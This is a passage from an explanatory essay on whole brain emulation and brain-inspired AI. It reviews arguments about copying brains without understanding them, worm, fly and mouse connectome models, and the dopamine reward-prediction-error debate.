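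Slow effects like this may be common. Some receptors simply let ions into the cell when a neurotransmitter arrives, which is easy to model. Others, called metabotropic receptors, start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell that can have almost any effect over almost any period. They may change how a synapse learns, which genes are active, or how much of another signalling chemical the cell makes. Non-neuronal cells called astrocytes also have slow effects. In the brain's daily clock, their gene activity rises and falls over hours and influences when an animal moves about.

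Byrnes also doubts that a model can safely ignore whatever neurons store in their gene activity, even if that is only a small part of memory. A commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a LessWrong discussion of a plan for fast emulation, gave the roundworm as an example. Part of what it learns about temperature depends on protein signalling inside a single neuron, which a scan of its synapses would miss. Resetting this takes several hours and requires new proteins.

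Suppose a team runs its model of a circuit and the output is wrong. The model might be missing a receptor, switching on a gene three hours late, or wired incorrectly. If the team knows what the circuit is for, it can ask which of these errors would disrupt that function and whether there is an easy substitute. Without that knowledge, the team knows only that the model is wrong, and even a fairly good match is hard to interpret because nobody can say how close is close enough. A participant in the LessWrong discussion similarly worried that researchers would keep adjusting the parameters until a bad model happened to fit.

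The recordings needed to test a whole-brain model neuron by neuron don't exist yet. With them, testing could be enough, because the first simulated neuron to differ from the real one would give the team a clue to where the error is, even if they didn't know what the circuit was for. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has individually recorded at least 95 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain, and the best result in larval zebrafish covers about 80 percent of the brain. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a post announcing their report, connectomes are growing much faster than recordings, so researchers will have to infer what neurons do mainly from their structure and molecules. Short recordings would also miss slow processes, such as one that takes eight hours.

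Byrnes also compares the number of different components that researchers must characterise to copy a brain without understanding it (N) with the number of functional parts they must explain to understand it (M). He suspects the two are about equal, whereas someone who thinks the brain consists of a few kinds of neuron arranged into countless little machines would expect N to be much smaller. His reason is that the components are so varied. In the thalamus, for instance, some synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends its signal from a dendrite. He also thinks M can't be more than hundreds or a few thousand, since humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes and those have to build the rest of the body as well.

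But the same genes also have to produce all the cell types, so this limit doesn't show that M is smaller than N. Many laboratories can share the work of measuring cell types, while explaining a circuit requires somebody to have the right idea. If N and M are similar, I expect money to speed up measuring more than explaining.

### Reacting and learning

The disagreement looks different depending on how long the emulation has to last. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) separates the processes in a neuron by timescale:

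| Process | Timescale | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Forward dynamics | Milliseconds to seconds | The neuron's voltage, and whether it fires |
| Short-term plasticity | Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds | The strength of a synapse, temporarily |
| Long-term plasticity | Minutes to hours | The strength of a synapse, lastingly |
| Structural plasticity | Days to weeks | Which synapses exist |

Hanson's view is most plausible for the forward dynamics. Biologists have known the basic equations for decades, and even simplified models reproduce the spikes of real neurons in the cases researchers have been able to check. Researchers haven't settled how much detail a neuron model needs, and a version that follows the signals within each dendrite may take 100 times as much computing. Still, people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often think and speak, which suggests that an emulation could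 work despite moderate errors in its neuron models.

The update rules, which cover the lasting changes, are much harder. To see how particular synapses change over a day, researchers would have to image the same tissue twice, but the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue. Existing models of learning at synapses fit laboratory experiments, but nobody knows whether they hold for ordinary brain activity. They also leave out sleep, stress and hormones, all of which affect learning. Small chemical changes matter too. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair memory, and a change of one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might at first resemble a person on long-term medication. That might be good enough for Hanson over an afternoon's work, but errors in learning can build up.

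Researchers could in principle measure the update rules without understanding them. They would grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, wait, and record the cells' molecular state, repeating this until they could predict how a neuron of any type would change under any input. Nobody knows how many measurements this would take, but the post estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

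Would these measurements reveal the brain's learning algorithm? Suppose they showed that a synapse in the cortex changes its strength w by

Δw = η · x · y · m

where x is the activity of the sending neuron, y the activity of the receiving neuron, m the local level of some neuromodulator and η a constant. A team could use this rule to update every synapse in its model without knowing what the circuit learns, because that depends on what controls m. If m rises when a reward is better than expected, the circuit learns to get rewards. If m rises whenever something unfamiliar happens, the circuit learns to remember unusual events.

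The rule alone is therefore not algorithm-level understanding. But a team with an emulation would also have the wiring that controls m, and could change the model's inputs and observe the effects, which is much easier than in a living brain. In an essay for Asimov Press, Schons argues for roughly this order, in which researchers come to understand brains by building them. If the measured rules were simple, I think someone would probably work out the algorithm soon after getting them to run, and perhaps before anyone had scanned a whole human brain. If they were an enormous table of fitted numbers, the model might learn perfectly well without anyone understanding how. AI developers who wanted to reuse it anyway would also need to know how a young brain is wired before it has learned much, which a scan of an adult doesn't show.

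### Davidad's fast route

The researcher David Dalrymple (known as Davidad) presented a plan for emulating a human brain quickly at an Oxford workshop in May 2023. He called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human emulations before 2040, given unlimited funding. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises the talk, and the LessWrong discussion covers the details.

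The plan depends on an argument about speed. People can react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster. Chemicals can't spread much further than across a synapse in that time, so any other fast signalling has to be electrical. Electrical signals in tissue depend on voltage differences across membranes. The processing behind quick reactions therefore happens in membranes and synapses, and an emulation can ignore most of the rest of the cell.

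Davidad thinks an emulation needs data on the proteins embedded in the membranes as well as the membranes' shapes, because the proteins determine how a neuron responds. Dozens of kinds may matter. The connectomics researcher Sebastian Seung has suggested that the brain has only a few hundred types of cell, recognisable by shape, which would make these proteins predictable. Davidad considers that unlikely, because much of what people remember probably depends on how many receptors each synapse has. So the plan uses fluorescent labels for the proteins, together with expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can see fine detail. Davidad thought there was about a 70 percent chance that labelling enough of the proteins would be a serious obstacle.

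The cost comes mainly from the microscopes. A human brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres, which grows to 1.9 cubic metres when the tissue is swollen to 11 times its size in each direction. One microscope scans about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres per second, so the scan would take 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds of microscope time. Finishing in ten years would require about 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each. The whole project might take 15 years and cost $500 billion. If the size and shape of a synapse turned out to predict its receptors after all, X-rays from particle accelerators could image the brain with about $3 billion of equipment.

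Davidad would use brain organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory, to turn the scan into a working model. Researchers would record an organoid's activity while it was alive, then scan it, and train an AI to predict the activity from the scan. This is a serious attempt to meet Byrnes's objection, since the team could check its model against the recorded activity without knowing what the neurons were for. But an organoid's activity serves no function, so a good match wouldn't show that the model had kept everything a person needs to think.

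The argument about speed also applies only to fast processes, and several commenters objected that most of what we value in human thought takes longer than a few seconds. Davidad agreed that any process he knew of would probably produce only a frozen emulation, which couldn't master a new field. One participant guessed that a copy of an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, made just before the exam, would still do well. Byrnes thought that was possible, because most of the learning happened in the months of practice beforehand, but he saw little point in an emulated physicist who could never build on a new idea. Davidad has since stopped pursuing the plan.

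### Training a network to imitate a brain

Another group at the same workshop wanted to skip most of the biology. Jacob Cannell, a member of the group, described its plan in a comment on Byrnes's post. Cameras and sensors would record a real mouse in great detail, and researchers would build a simulated copy of the mouse and its surroundings. They would then train an artificial neural network to control the simulated body until it behaved like the real animal. A second network would learn to predict the first network's settings from brain scans, so that researchers could turn a scan of another mouse into a model of that mouse. Cannell says this does not strictly require neuroscience, although knowing how the brain is organised would make the training more efficient.

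The result would be a simulation by the roadmap's definition, because the network's internal rules needn't match the brain's. Davidad thought that a network trained on neural activity would have more to learn from than one trained on words, but it could still fail in situations unlike its training data. An emulation built from a scan should handle such situations better, if its builders have got the mechanism right. The shortage of recordings is a problem for the network approach too. Netholabs, a British startup, is collecting long recordings of brain activity and natural behaviour, and hopes to learn how model quality improves with more data.

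Imitating brains may be more useful for building AI than for copying a particular person. In *WBE and DRL* (2018), Gwern proposed using recordings from many people as extra training data for ordinary neural networks, so that the networks learn what human brains have in common. For example, a network learning to drive could be shown where human drivers look, so it wouldn't have to discover which parts of the scene are important. *Brain2Model Transfer* (2025) reports tests of a similar idea on a memory-based decision task and on reconstructing road scenes for self-driving cars. The networks trained with brain activity learned faster and made more accurate predictions than those trained without it.

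These are narrow tasks, and Gwern suspected that using much more ordinary data would usually work better. But Gwern also thought that imitation could produce general AI long before anyone emulated a brain, because it doesn't require a complete scan or enough computing power to simulate every neuron. If that happened, premise 1 would be false, since general AI would have come before emulation without anyone needing to understand the brain's parts.

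## What have computer models of worm, fly and mouse brains shown?

Researchers can already test this argument on small animals. They have complete wiring maps of a worm and a fly, so they can build a running model from a map and see what it does before anyone adds knowledge of what the circuits are for. If the model behaved like the animal, Hanson's view that people can copy a brain without understanding it would look much stronger. Byrnes's doubts would look much more justified if modellers kept having to add that knowledge themselves.

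Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum standard for calling a model a whole-brain emulation. The model must include at least 95 percent of the neurons, follow an accurate map of their synapses, represent the differences between cell types, and simulate activity at the timescale of individual spikes. The standard doesn't require learning, so a model that can't learn could meet it.

### The worm

Biologists have had the wiring of the roundworm's 302 neurons since 1986 and now have about ten maps of whole worm nervous systems. But a worm constantly bends and moves, which makes individual neurons hard to track in a recording, and the best recordings still cover only about half of them. Virtual C. elegans, a 2005 model of how the worm controls its movements, needed machine learning to estimate missing properties of the cells, as Zanichelli and colleagues recount.

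*OpenWorm*, a 2018 overview of the open-source project, describes a simulated worm nervous system joined to a simulated body that moves through fluid or gel. Project leaders had expected success by 2014, or by 2020 at the latest, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). That forecast treated the simulated worms' failure to crawl or eat after ten years as a sign that something was missing "on the algorithm side". Zanichelli and colleagues blame missing measurements and poor coordination between laboratories. Their explanation is more convincing, because a modeller who doesn't know how strong the synapses are could fail even with the right algorithm. The project was also a poor guide to AI timelines, because engineers building AI directly produced ChatGPT in the same period, although nobody could simulate a worm.

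Lei Ma's team has since built a simulated worm that moves, BAAIWorm, which it published in December 2024. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes a model that divides each neuron into segments and includes both chemical synapses and gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells. Food in the simulated surroundings stimulates the sensory neurons, the network's activity contracts some of the body's 96 muscles, and the resulting movement changes what the worm senses next.

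The BAAIWorm team took the wiring and the cells' electrical properties from experiments, but adjusted the strengths and delays of the connections until the network's activity matched what biologists had observed. Disturbing the synapses changed how the simulated worm moved, so the movement depends on the model's connections, but nobody knows whether the measured wiring would have produced it without the fitting. The team also simplified the senses. To measure what BAAIWorm had to fit, researchers would need to run several kinds of experiment on the same worm and repeat them on many worms, according to The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*.

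### A fly brain made of identical neurons

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of the whole brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier release of the map into a working model of 127,400 neurons. All of them follow the same two equations:

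dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T,  dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V₀ its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g the input it has recently received. The input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage drifts back to rest with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each neuron it connects to then gains or loses 0.275 millivolts of input for every synapse between them. With these numbers, a resting neuron needs signals through about 160 excitatory synapses at once to fire.

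The map supplied only the connections and the number of synapses in each. The team decided whether each neuron excites or inhibits others based on its neurotransmitter, which software had predicted from the microscope images. In the model, every neuron is silent until stimulated. The team tuned a single number, the 0.275 millivolts, so that a moderate sugar signal would bring a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80 percent of its maximum firing rate. MN9 lifts the base of the proboscis, the tube a fly eats with.

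The team tuned the model on the path from sugar to MN9, so sugar making MN9 fire does not test the model. The neurons in between are a better test. Earlier experiments had found ten cell types that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, and eight could activate MN9. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations.

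The team then used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in live flies, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 of them would activate MN9, and ten did. So did four of the 95 that it had predicted would not. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91 percent were right, or 84 percent without the light experiments. The overall figure overstates how well the model predicts, because most of the 106 types do not activate MN9, and answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 of them. The model's ten correct predictions out of 11 are more impressive. The 91 percent also covers only feeding and the grooming of the antennae, as *Муха на экране*, a Russian review of the fly models in Троицкий вариант, points out, although people have quoted it as the accuracy of a copied fly brain.

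For short neural paths, these results support Hanson. The team had to know which cells taste sugar and what MN9 does, but not what the neurons in between do. Making every synapse 30 percent stronger or weaker lowered accuracy only to between 85 and 88 percent, as one would expect if a few variables carry most of the signal. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed it. Biologists had thought these neurons attracted flies to food.

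The model's failures fit Byrnes's concerns. It missed a cell type called Phantom, probably because Phantom inhibits other inhibitory neurons, and inhibition has no effect in a network that starts out silent. It also missed Usnea, which seems to signal with neuropeptides, small proteins that the model leaves out. Shiu and colleagues expect the model to do badly wherever such chemicals matter a lot. It also gives all neurons the same properties, so it falls short of the minimum standard for an emulation.

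### A circuit whose job people could guess

Cells in the fly's visual system differ too much to be modelled with one set of numbers. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled 64 types of these cells, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. They knew the wiring, but that left 734 unknown numbers for how quickly each type of cell responds, its resting voltage, and how strong a single synapse is between any two types.

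The team found values for the model's 734 adjustable numbers by guessing that the circuit detects motion, which biologists had long studied in this part of the brain. They showed the model video clips and used backpropagation, the procedure that trains language models, to adjust the numbers until a small additional network could estimate the direction and speed of movement from the model's activity. They used no recordings from real neurons in the training.

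It trained 50 models this way and compared the ten best with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some cells respond when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Together, the models correctly predicted which change each cell type responds to for all 32 types where biologists knew the answer. They also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion and that the cells that feed them do not.

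The team then tested models without the task or without the detailed wiring. With the correct wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the models still did well on light and dark but badly on the direction of motion. With the task but only a coarse map of which cell types connect, they predicted neural activity poorly. Even with both the wiring and the task, the 50 models differed. One kind of T4 cell preferred upward motion in some of them, as it does in a real fly, but downward motion in others, which did the task almost as well.

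Byrnes could fairly cite this as support, because knowing the circuit's function made up for missing measurements. But the team didn't need to know how the circuit performed that function. The mechanism emerged in the trained model, where a T4 cell detects motion by combining quick excitation with delayed inhibition from a neighbouring point, as experiments had also found. Modellers would find it much harder to do the same for a part of the brain whose function they can't specify well enough to train a network to perform it.

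### A fly brain in a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. The company said it had uploaded a fly, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse within two years. Eon's own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the work more modestly, as a combination of Shiu's brain model, the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues, and NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of the fly's body. Shiu now works at Eon. The brain model and the simulated body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds.

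A real fly's brain controls its legs through more than 1,000 descending neurons, which run to the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon's brain model has no nerve cord. The engineers picked a few descending neurons whose roles biologists knew, such as two that steer and one that sets walking speed. They set by hand how strongly each one affects the body, and used controllers trained to imitate real flies to move the legs. Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from the positions of its steering wheel and pedals. The company also calls the simulated fly's vision "decorative", because what the fly sees hardly affects what it does.

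About two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a network with a roundworm's wiring to a simulated fly's body. The group trained a second network to turn the worm's motor neuron activity into leg movements, and the combination walked like a fly. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, one of the researchers behind the visual model, thinks that any random network joined to the body in Eon's way might make it walk too. Shiu partly agreed, saying that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

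The worm-brained fly shows that realistic walking is poor evidence for a brain model when someone has trained the part that moves the legs. It doesn't undermine the earlier feeding results, which Shiu and colleagues tested neuron by neuron in live flies. But the fly in the video walks because engineers knew what walking looks like and which neurons command it, so the video provides little evidence about whether a brain can work in a body without such knowledge.

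### Adding the nerve cord

Two fly maps published in 2026 include the nerve cord. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes the map of a female, which appeared in *Nature* in June. In September, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the first complete map of a male's central nervous system in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It has 166,700 neurons and about 124 million synapses, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. With these maps, modellers can follow a signal from a sense organ to a muscle without choosing the descending neurons themselves.

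In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran the female map with Shiu's equations and changed none of the numbers. They tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, and wrote down beforehand what would count as success. Seven passed, including those for tasting sugar and detecting an approaching object. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least 2 percent of the synapses on the neuron they were meant to drive.

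The team could identify why several of the others failed. A large neuron called the giant fibre makes a fly leap into the air, but in the model it couldn't activate the jumping muscle's motor neuron. In real flies, gap junctions, which the map doesn't show, help connect the two. When the team added a connection by hand, the pathway worked. Some neurons steer a fly by reducing activity on one side of the body, which is impossible in a silent network. The team could diagnose these failures because biologists had already worked out what the neurons do.

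The model's sense of smell went wrong in a different way. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 percent of the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body neurons that store memories of odours. In the model, any odour activated 68 percent of them, and two thirds kept firing after the odour had gone. To bring the figure down, the team cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15 percent of its original value. They chose that value by comparing the model with real flies, which required a measurement of the circuit's normal behaviour that the wiring map doesn't provide.

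Inside a simulated body, the model reached 95 percent of 32 odour sources in a series of walled arenas, while a version with shuffled connections reached 18 percent. This gap is weaker evidence that the wiring produces navigation than it appears, because the researchers wrote the rule for turning themselves. Their program multiplied the difference in odour between the fly's left and right by a number from the network that measures how attractive the odour is. When they fixed that number at a constant, a fly with no mushroom body found every source in a test arena, and one with shuffled connections found most. Minnick and colleagues accept that they haven't shown that the network computes which way to turn.

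In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt a published odour-navigation model of this design and also found that the navigation came from the hand-written rule. Muñoz Arias then ran the male and female maps in simulated bodies to see which behaviours the wiring produces without such a rule. Sugar made the fly extend its proboscis. When something pushed a leg joint, the motor neurons that resist the push became more active. This reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests that replaced the muscles with motors, springs or other artificial muscles. But neither fly could stand on its six legs without tipping over, and Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers, which the network could then steer, to make them walk or fly steadily.

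The study shuffled connections in several ways to find out how exact the wiring has to be. Feeding still worked when neurons swapped partners with others of the same type, but failed when the number of synapses in each connection changed. Since a fly has far fewer cell types than neurons, this is encouraging for emulating a typical fly, but less so for copying an individual, whose memories may be stored in the differences between cells of the same type.

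Differences between the two maps are hard to interpret. The male model turned to follow a moving pattern in both directions, but the female model turned only to the right because nobody had identified most of the cells in her left eye. Some differences are real, though, and according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 12 percent of neurons in the male brain show wiring differences between the sexes. Errors can also change the results a lot. With the same equations and the same strength per synapse, strong sugar made MN9 fire about 91 times per second on the 2024 map in Muñoz Arias's test, but only about twice per second in the model of Minnick and colleagues. Someone copying a particular brain would have to tell such errors apart from the real differences between that brain and others.

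### Recordings in place of a theory

No complete map of a mouse brain exists. In 2025 a project called MICrONS published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before the researchers cut up the tissue, they had recorded the activity of many of these neurons while the mouse watched videos.

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained an artificial network to predict such recordings. They gave it the video, the mouse's gaze direction, its pupil width and how much it was running. They trained the network's shared core on more than 900 minutes of recordings of about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. For each new mouse, they kept the core fixed and trained only the parts that link it to that animal's neurons.

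The team scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is the best that any model could do, given the noise in the recordings. With the shared core, a network needed less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse to score 0.65, while networks trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour. The network was trained only on natural videos, but it also predicted responses to flashing dots, drifting stripes and visual noise. Its accuracy improved mainly because the team had more data, as has often happened with language models.

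Wang and colleagues built their network without using the wiring or specifying what the visual cortex is for. The models of the fly's eye, by contrast, failed to predict the direction of motion until Lappalainen and colleagues trained them on a task. But Lappalainen and colleagues used no recordings, while Wang and colleagues had hours of them. Modellers seem to need either a good idea of what a circuit does or a great deal of data on what its neurons do. Wiring maps are growing much faster than recordings, so people trying to emulate a human brain would probably be in a similar position to the fly modellers, and would need a good idea of what its circuits do.

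The mouse network is also a simulation, which is a weaker kind of copy than an emulation. It predicts neurons' activity while a mouse watches a screen, but it doesn't contain the mouse's memories or any mechanism for choosing the mouse's next action.

It has still helped researchers understand the cortex. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used a network of this sort to search for changes to an image that don't affect a neuron's response. Neurons tended to be unaffected by more changes than the neurons that send them signals, which suggests how the cortex might pick out an object against a complicated background. In this case, researchers had an accurate prediction first and then used it to find a principle.

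In 2025 researchers in the United States and Japan used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, SciTechDaily reported. Each neuron has branches and electrical signals that vary across its membrane, so the model is far more biologically detailed than any of the fly models. The researchers built it from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections, which combine data from many mice, so it isn't a copy of any one animal's cortex. They hope to use it to study how seizures and Alzheimer's disease spread. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, called it "a technical milestone". The simulation shows that a computer can run this many detailed neurons, but not that the neurons do what a mouse's cortex does.

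### Which models learn, and what AI developers have used

Nearly all these models are frozen, meaning that their connection strengths don't change as they run. This is true of Shiu's fly brain, Eon's embodied version and the networks in *The cyborg fly*. The visual models of the fly and the mouse had their parameters changed by training, but the training used machine-learning procedures rather than the animal's own, and it ended before the tests began. Update rules are much harder to measure than wiring. Most of the models reproduce only parts of the animal's behaviour, so they don't qualify even as frozen emulations. Shiu and colleagues had to test their predictions on other flies because the fly whose brain was mapped was dead.

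The model by Minnick and colleagues is a partial exception. They let the synapses that carry signals out of the Kenyon cells weaken when a punishment signal arrived, as earlier experiments had shown they do in real flies. Before training, all 20 simulated flies walked to the odour, and afterwards none did. But in the unadjusted network, punishment without the odour had the same effect, because most Kenyon cells were firing anyway. The flies learned to avoid the odour specifically only in the version whose synapses the team had weakened to match real flies. The team also supplied the punishment signal themselves. So the only fly model here that learns does so because biologists had already worked out part of how flies learn, which is the order Byrnes expects.

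None of these projects reports an algorithm that AI developers have since used, though some researchers hope the work will inform AI design. *From small brains to smart machines*, a review of research on the worm, suggests that its compact circuits could serve as a reference for designing small, robust networks for robots. Carlos Ribeiro, whose team contributed to the male fly map, said in Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* that the fly's architecture "could suggest principles" for more efficient artificial systems.

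The model that comes closest to a success does not depend on understanding how the brain works. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly's wiring as the layout of an artificial network and trained it to control a simulated fly. The network learned faster than networks with rewired or random connections, and faster than a standard design. So far this advantage has been shown only for moving a fly's body, which the wiring evolved to do. If it carried over to other tasks, engineers could benefit from a connectome without knowing why its layout helps, much as a rival might reuse a piece of emulated cortex.

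Most of the borrowing has been by brain modellers from AI research. They have taken backpropagation, reinforcement learning and the idea of training one large network on pooled data, and they use AI software to trace the neurons in their maps. Direct work on AI has therefore improved brain models, but AI developers have yet to get an algorithm from those models.

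## How much is known about what the basal ganglia, the cortex and other parts do?

The argument for brain-inspired AI depends on researchers working out the algorithms used by at least some parts of the brain. So far they have come closest with the basal ganglia. They have useful but partial theories of the cerebellum and the hippocampus. For the cortex, which an AI designer would most like to understand, they have several rival theories and no agreement.

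### Dopamine and the basal ganglia

The neuroscientists who told Shane Legg in 2009 that they mostly knew how the brain learns from reward were probably thinking of a theory about dopamine. The neurons that release this chemical sit in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, and many of their axons run to the striatum, the main input area of the basal ganglia. Schultz, Dayan and Montague proposed in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997) that these neurons signal a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected.

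The evidence came from recordings of single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever when a light came on, and then received a reward such as a drop of juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the reward. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the reward. If a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual just when the juice was due. This was more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to mark the time.

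Temporal-difference learning, the method Legg expected the brain to use, explains all three results. The learner keeps a forecast, V, of how much reward is still to come, and at every moment it calculates

error = r + γV(next) − V(current)

Here r is the reward just received, V(current) is the learner's forecast a moment ago, V(next) is its new forecast, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The learner then changes the old forecast by a fraction of the error.

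Suppose a light always comes on shortly before a drop of juice worth 1, γ is 1, and the animal corrects its forecast by half of each error. The animal can't predict the light, so its forecast before the light stays at 0. When the light appears, the forecast jumps from 0 to V, the value the animal has learned to give the light, so the error is V. When the juice arrives, there is no more to come, so the error is 1 + 0 − V.

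| Trial | Value of the light (V) | Error at the light | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Over ten trials, the error moves from the juice to the light, as the monkeys' bursts of firing did. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 0.999, or about −1, which matches the drop in firing.

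The formula also explains an older finding called blocking. A rat learns that a light means food. An experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food still follows, but the rat learns nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

An animal can use the same signal to choose what to do by repeating actions that lead to positive errors and avoiding those that lead to negative ones. Schultz and colleagues suggested the striatum as one place where this could happen, because dopamine axons there end close to the synapses that carry signals from the cortex.

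Temporal-difference learning is easy to program, and programmers did so before neuroscientists applied it to dopamine. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced it in the early 1980s, inspired by data on animal behaviour. The monkey recordings helped neuroscientists understand what dopamine neurons might be doing, but AI developers learned little from them that was new.

This happened again in 2020. Ordinary temporal-difference learning forecasts only an average. If a cue leads to two drops of juice half the time and ten drops the other half, the forecast settles at six, an amount the animal never gets. AI researchers had found that their programs often learned much better from a range of forecasts, some optimistic and some pessimistic. The only change needed is to vary how strongly learners correct their forecasts after good and bad surprises. A learner that corrects more after good surprises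 ends up with a forecast above the average, and one that corrects more after bad surprises ends up below it.

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard then looked for such a range in mice. Their 2020 paper, *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, analyses recordings from mice that received drops of seven sizes at random. The dopamine neurons switched from reduced to increased firing at different drop sizes, whereas neurons that shared one forecast would all have switched at the same size. A drop of 5 microlitres raised the firing of 13 of the 40 neurons and lowered that of ten others. In a second task, one cue meant a 50 percent chance of reward. Ten of 31 neurons responded to it optimistically and nine pessimistically, when chance would have produced about three of either kind. Neurons that responded more steeply to better-than-expected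 rewards also tended to have more optimistic forecasts, as the theory predicts. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar range among neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates.

### The dispute over dopamine since 2022

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a rival theory, the adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR). In temporal-difference learning, the brain uses a cue to predict the reward that may follow. In ANCCR, as The Transmitter explains, the brain looks back from an important event, such as a reward, to find what came before it. In this theory, dopamine signals that an event's causes are worth learning, rather than that a prediction was wrong.

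*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, provides the most striking evidence for the rival theory. Two groups of mice learned that a short tone meant sugar water. One group waited about a minute between trials and got 50 pairings a day, while the other waited ten minutes and got six. The first group needed 94 pairings on average before the mice began licking at the tone, and the second needed 8.8. Both took about the same total time, so leaving out nine of every ten pairings made no difference to how long learning took. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 pairings in the first group and 3.6 in the second. The same relationship between spacing and learning held when the tone predicted a shock.

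In standard models, the modeller chooses how much an animal learns from each trial, and more pairings in an hour mean more learning. A modeller could reconcile temporal-difference learning with the evidence by making the amount learned per trial proportional to the time between rewards, but that theory, unlike ANCCR, gives no reason to do so.

Other recent work favours the older theory. Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard trained mice by pairing an odour with artificial stimulation of dopamine axons, in place of a real reward. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports that stimulating one type of striatal neuron made dopamine neurons fire a burst and then go quiet. This delay means that the circuit in effect subtracts the previous value from the present one, which is the V(next) − V(current) part of the formula. It did this even in untrained mice,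 so the subtraction appears to be innate. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR and took part in the experiment on spacing, told Mesa that the result doesn't totally rule out his theory, because ANCCR also involves a difference between the current state and the previous one. Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), in *Dopamine and learning*, describe another study that favours prediction errors over the idea that dopamine just makes a reward seem more valuable.

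The two sides also disagree about what particular experiments mean. Animals lose interest in a cue if rewards start to arrive without it. Qian and colleagues found that this effect is weaker when a second cue announces the extra rewards, and took this as evidence that the brain looks forward. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* answers that the mice may have learned to treat the two cues as alike. Every reward would then still seem to follow a familiar cue, so a brain that looks back would also show the weaker effect.

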